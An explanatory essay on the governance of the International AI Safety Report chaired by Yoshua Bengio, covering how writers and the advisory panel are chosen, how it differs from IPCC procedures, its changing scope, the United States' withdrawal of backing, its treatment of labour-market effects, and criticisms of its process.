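At Bletchley Park, the UK government did not say how Bengio would choose his fellow writers or what the country representatives could do to their text. It settled both points on 1 February 2024 in a short document of principles and procedures, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The government wrote in its announcement that similar initiatives such as the IPCC had inspired the principles, which add to the terms agreed at Bletchley a duty to set out where experts agree and disagree. The procedures follow the IPCC much less closely, giving the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording.

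### Who commissions the report and who writes it

Britain appointed Bengio and also provides most of the organisation behind the report. Officials at the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, run the secretariat with staff of Mila, a research institute in Montréal. Bengio founded Mila and was its scientific director when he took the job, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK to Chair the "State of the Science" Report*. The procedures contain no budget and no information on whether the writers are paid. Britain evidently pays its own officials, and the Crown owns the report's copyright.

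The chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers who guide them. The secretariat manages recruitment and advises on the mix of people, but it cannot overrule the chair. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not nominate writers. No rule reserves places for authors from developing countries, although the chair should seek a range of views and backgrounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 30 writers, nearly all at institutions in North America and Europe. The senior advisers came from a somewhat wider range of countries, including Brazil, Chile and China.

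Writers may use research that has not been through peer review, because the field moves too fast to wait for it, but they must use high-quality sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They must also disclose contributors' interests, though this rule does not bar anyone from taking part. The 2024 interim report, for instance, notes beside the names of two senior advisers that they had contributed before taking jobs at Meta and the American AI Safety Institute.

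### What the Expert Advisory Panel may change

Each country at Bletchley could nominate one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, and so could the EU and the UN. The OECD joined after the interim report. Bengio chairs the panel, which must meet at least twice while a report is being prepared. In the first round, its members commented on the scope and later on a full draft.

Members can persuade the writers but cannot outvote them. Bengio and the secretariat have to seek consensus, and if they fail, Bengio decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. According to the UK government's list of members, they are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, which may be difficult for those who disagree with them.

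The interim report, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, has an appendix of differing views with two entries, both from the Irish member, Ciarán Seoighe. He found the general tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on the effects of AI on education, democracy and the flow of information, and called the failure to cover human rights assessments a significant omission. The contents pages of the two full editions list no such appendix, perhaps because members were happier with those drafts or because they settled for less than they wanted.

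Since October 2025, the lists of contributors have included a disclaimer. In the first of two updates published that autumn, the UK government states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. The disclaimer makes it easier for a government to keep a nominee on the panel, but it also makes having one there less valuable.

### Who else reads the drafts

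Subject experts outside the team read the early drafts. The writers then combine the drafts into a single text, and the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations comment on it. The writers adopt their suggestions "where appropriate".

Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel was a Sony executive. After the report came out, he asked companies and civil society for evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the next edition, and OpenAI joined them for the one after.

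The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, but these procedures do not require the secretariat to do so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these companies corrected mistakes or played down a risk. Publishing the comments and replies would take little time and would resolve many suspicions about both companies and governments.

### What the report gains and loses without government approval

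| Step | IPCC | State of the Science report |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Governments elect the Bureau | Britain appointed the chair |
| Scope and outline | Governments agree them | The chair decides, with the panel's advice |
| Writers | The Bureau selects them from nominees and others | The chair appoints them |
| Outside review | Any expert may volunteer; comments and replies are public | Subject experts, companies and civil society; no duty to publish comments |
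| Governments' comments | Each government sends one set on the second draft | Nominees comment on drafts and at meetings |
| Dissent | Governments may have their views recorded | Panel members may have theirs noted |
| Final text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair decides the wording |

The last row accounts for most of the difference in speed. Bengio's team delivered the interim report about six months after Britain commissioned it, and full editions have followed roughly once a year.

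The chair can also add material after the writing has ended. Work on the first full edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, including one that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note under his own name, warning readers that AI had become more capable since the team had assessed the risks. If delegates had just spent a week agreeing every line of a summary, they would hardly have let him do so without another negotiation.

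The process also makes the report more independent, because no delegation can keep an unwelcome sentence out of the summary. In the climate panel's 2023 synthesis, a line on fossil fuels was kept out that way. A government that dislikes a finding in the AI report has to persuade Bengio that the evidence is against it.

Governments have not agreed to anything in the report. Each edition carries a disclaimer distancing it from the views of the governments that supported it, so a minister can welcome the report and still dispute its findings. That is harder for a government that has approved an IPCC summary.

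The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course for the UN's panel. An advisory council could amend the experts' text if two-thirds of its members backed each change, and would approve the final version by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority. This was meant to encourage political support without giving any one country a veto. A large enough bloc could still rewrite a finding for political reasons, and voting on amendments would take time. Bletchley's arrangement is probably better for a yearly report on a technology that can change between the last draft and publication. The Oxford plan would suit a slower assessment meant to prepare for a treaty.

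### Editions, names and scope

By February 2024 Britain had renamed the State of the Science report the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, which *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety* describes as a rebranding. The cover of the interim report in May had the words in a slightly different order. Since January 2025 it has been called the International AI Safety Report. Unlike the original name, which described a type of document, the later names describe the report's subject and match the name of the summit that commissioned it.

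| Edition | Experts | Countries on the panel | Organisations on the panel | Systemic risks with their own section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30 | EU, UN | Jobs, global AI divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | Jobs, divide in AI research, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright |
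| Second full report, February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 | EU, OECD, UN | Jobs, human autonomy |

"Systemic risks" arise from the wide use of AI across society, rather than from misuse by an individual or a fault in a system. All three editions also cover misuse and malfunctions, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

Two shorter updates came out between the full editions, one in October 2025 on AI capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. In the second, the UK government states that thirty countries still had representatives on the panel. Although governments do not have to approve the report, publishing it once a year still proved too slow. The team argued that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report", according to *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with him in Transformer.

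The report's subject has changed along with its name. At Bletchley, frontier AI meant models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The second requirement is a problem because a model can stop qualifying when a rival releases a better one, even though millions of people still use it. Since 2024, Bengio's team has written about general-purpose AI, which only has to perform a wide variety of tasks. That includes older and weaker models but still excludes systems built for a single task, such as software that only scores loan applications. In practice, the team has still concentrated on the most capable systems.

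After what Bengio called extensive consultation, the team returned to the frontier in 2026 by limiting the second full edition to "emerging risks", which it defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It cited the Bletchley Declaration in support. This excluded bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The team also dropped the separate sections on market concentration and the divide between countries, though it still discussed the danger of relying on a few models and the uneven spread of AI. Seoighe had asked in 2024 for more attention to society and human rights, and the report has since moved away from that.

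### Which governments have backed it

The same 30 countries had nominees on the panel for the interim report and the first full edition. They included China and the United States, whose nominee, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. In February 2026, the United States was the only one of the 30 without a nominee. Bengio and colleagues write of nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only if the EU, the OECD and the UN are counted. In the abstract, Bengio lists 29 countries.

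Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reasons are unclear. American officials may have objected to the content, though they have not publicly said which passages. A general retreat from international bodies is a more likely explanation, because the United States announced its withdrawal from the IPCC in January 2026, weeks before the report came out, and later objected to the UN Scientific Panel.

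"Signing" overstates what the other 29 did. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair, describes the report as "backed by" a panel with nominees from these countries and organisations. A government backs an edition by supplying an adviser and leaving its name on the list, without accepting any of the conclusions.

The American government's refusal to put its name to the report therefore changed little in the text. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write it, and the leading American companies still reviewed it. The refusal matters more for what governments may do with the findings. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the notable AI models developed in 2024 came from the United States, so the American government is the one best placed to act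 on the report.

Under this procedure, the United States could only leave, whereas in a body that works by consensus it could have held out for changes or delayed publication. The report appeared on 3 February, in time for that month's summit in India.

### Jobs as a test of the scope

Guterres warned at Bletchley Park that AI could disrupt job markets and economies. The Chair's statement of the same day did not mention employment, but all three main editions of the report have a section on the labour market.

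The statement had limited the report to frontier AI but had not restricted which harms it could examine. The report could therefore cover the loss of lawyers' and programmers' jobs to frontier models that can draft contracts or write software. The procedures of February 2024 confirmed this by directing the writers to consider socio-economic evidence as well as technical research.

The interim report contained little evidence of harm that had already occurred. The spread of ChatGPT had reduced work and earnings for freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading. But the report also cited a survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in seven OECD countries, in which about 80% of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. Workers can become more productive and still lose their jobs, so neither finding does much to settle AI's overall effect on workers.

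The State of the Science report drew on economists, who disagreed about how AI would affect jobs. Some thought new jobs would replace lost ones, as in earlier waves of automation. More than 60% of employment in 2018 was in jobs whose titles had not existed in 1940. Others thought it plausible or even likely that AI would remove jobs faster than the economy created them. Even if total employment held up, people might be out of work while they retrained or moved, because the losses could fall on a few occupations while the gains spread across the whole economy. Many economists expected modest effects on the economy over the next decade, while some expected substantial ones within five to ten years.

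The State of the Science report also considered a more extreme case, in which AI could do almost any mental task more cheaply than people. The little research on this suggested that wages would collapse in many sectors and unemployment would be severe. The report said that most economists still regarded such scenarios as relatively fringe, but that there was some support among AI researchers for the view that progress could be rapid enough to make them possible. Reporting both views helps a minister, who might otherwise have heard from only one of the two professions.

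The interim report reached no firm conclusion on wages. AI might raise them at first by making workers more productive, then push them down as more people competed for the remaining tasks. The report was a little more definite about inequality. One simulation suggested that widespread adoption could widen the wage gap between high-income and low-income occupations in advanced economies by 10% within a decade. The report also warned that rich countries might gain sooner than poor ones, a concern close to Guterres's.

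The first full edition kept the subject under the heading "Labour market risks" and gave it about nine pages, up from three in the interim report. Its senior advisers included the economists Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund. In his late note on o3, Bengio named the labour market among the areas that the model's results might affect. The two updates of autumn 2025 dealt with capabilities and safeguards rather than surveying the risks generally.

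In the 2026 edition, the writers cut the list of systemic risks from six to two, keeping jobs but dropping several harms that had as good a claim to be included. The section on jobs is now called "Labour market impacts", which leaves room for gains as well as losses. It is hard to find a principle in the Bletchley texts for including unemployment but not discrimination, since the Declaration mentions both employment and bias. The writers evidently judged that more capable models would change the threat to jobs more than the other problems. That judgement is reasonable, but governments had not made it in 2023.

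The scope agreed at Bletchley was therefore less narrow than it looked, and much depends on how the chair interprets it. The report still excludes a warehouse robot that can do only one task, however many people it replaces, and it does not try to assess the benefits of AI in full. The UN Scientific Panel has a wider remit, and its first report includes economic implications as one of seven areas, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That panel could not reach confident conclusions about jobs either, so the lack of good data may be a bigger obstacle than the scope.

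### Objections to the way the report is made

One objection is that the British secretariat can influence which of the panel's comments get attention, because it collates them and coordinates the edits that follow. It also advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. Most of the secretariat is housed in an institute that tests AI models, so the institute's own findings may be part of the evidence under review.

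Bengio replies that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence, which he wrote was important to him. Mila's share in the work is a further check, but a limited one because of its ties to him. Britain has also accepted that the arrangement should be temporary. It agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on "a suitable long-term international home" (UK government, 2025). A year later the same two organisations were still running it. A move to the UN or the OECD would end the appearance of national control, but member states might then ask to approve the text, and the report would lose its main advantage.

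The dependence on Bengio is harder to defend. He signed the extinction statement in 2023 and makes the final decisions on the text. He also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel and is a member of the EU's. If he misjudges a risk, the same mistake could appear in the advice of all three bodies. The procedures include no rule for choosing his successor or for replacing a chair who has lost the panel's confidence. In January 2025 the British government announced only that he would continue for that year.

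Bengio writes the report with other contributors, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, both known for their scepticism about extreme claims for AI. The contributors state in the first two editions that they continue to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". Bengio also tries to keep his roles as researcher and chair separate. He was speaking as a researcher when he told Transformer that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. These are good reasons to trust the present report, but they depend on the present chair. Letting the panel elect the next chair for a fixed term would be an easy improvement, and it would not give governments control over the wording.

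Critics also disagree with the choice of risks. Seoighe's complaint about tone has some force, since a report that describes dangers without weighing them against the benefits will be gloomy. The writers reply that they were asked about safety, and that people will enjoy the benefits only if someone manages the risks. Another complaint is that the 2026 edition neglects harms that people already suffer. Bengio and colleagues leave most of these to the UN panel. This division makes sense in principle, but the panel had not yet published anything when they made the choice, and it relies on donations.

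Like the chair of any panel without legal powers, the report's chair also cannot make companies disclose information they withhold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that leading developers have more capable systems in-house than those the public can use.

### Whether governments have used it

Governments have received the report. Each main edition came out shortly before an international summit: the interim report before Seoul in May 2024, and the full reports before Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Ministers from South Korea, France and India have written forewords. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the findings for an Australian audience and names the country's representative on the panel. Members are supposed to arrange this kind of promotion.

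It is much harder to show that the report has changed a decision. The UK government's press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight in first ever independent, international scientific report*, quotes Michelle Donelan, the British minister who commissioned the report, predicting that it would play "a substantial role" in the discussions at Seoul. She was not a neutral judge, and she was speaking before the summit. The three outside experts quoted in praise of the report had all contributed to it.

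Bengio and colleagues note that since the first full edition, China, the EU and the United States have all called for or begun measures, such as safety evaluations and incident reporting, to produce more evidence about AI risks. They do not claim credit for this, and each government had its own reasons to act. The UN Scientific Panel has borrowed most visibly from the report. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures and governments that wait for proof may act too late. Xinhua reported that five months later the UN panel presented almost the same problem as a crucial challenge for decision-makers. Bengio helps to lead both bodies, so the similarity is better evidence of his influence than of the report's effect on governments.

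Bengio told Transformer before the India summit that he did not expect treaties to come out of it, though such meetings help countries to coordinate informally. Because the report makes no recommendations, a government can act on it without citing it, which would make its influence hard to trace. The governments that commissioned Bengio's report have not yet agreed on anything comparable to the convention that followed the IPCC's first report within two years.
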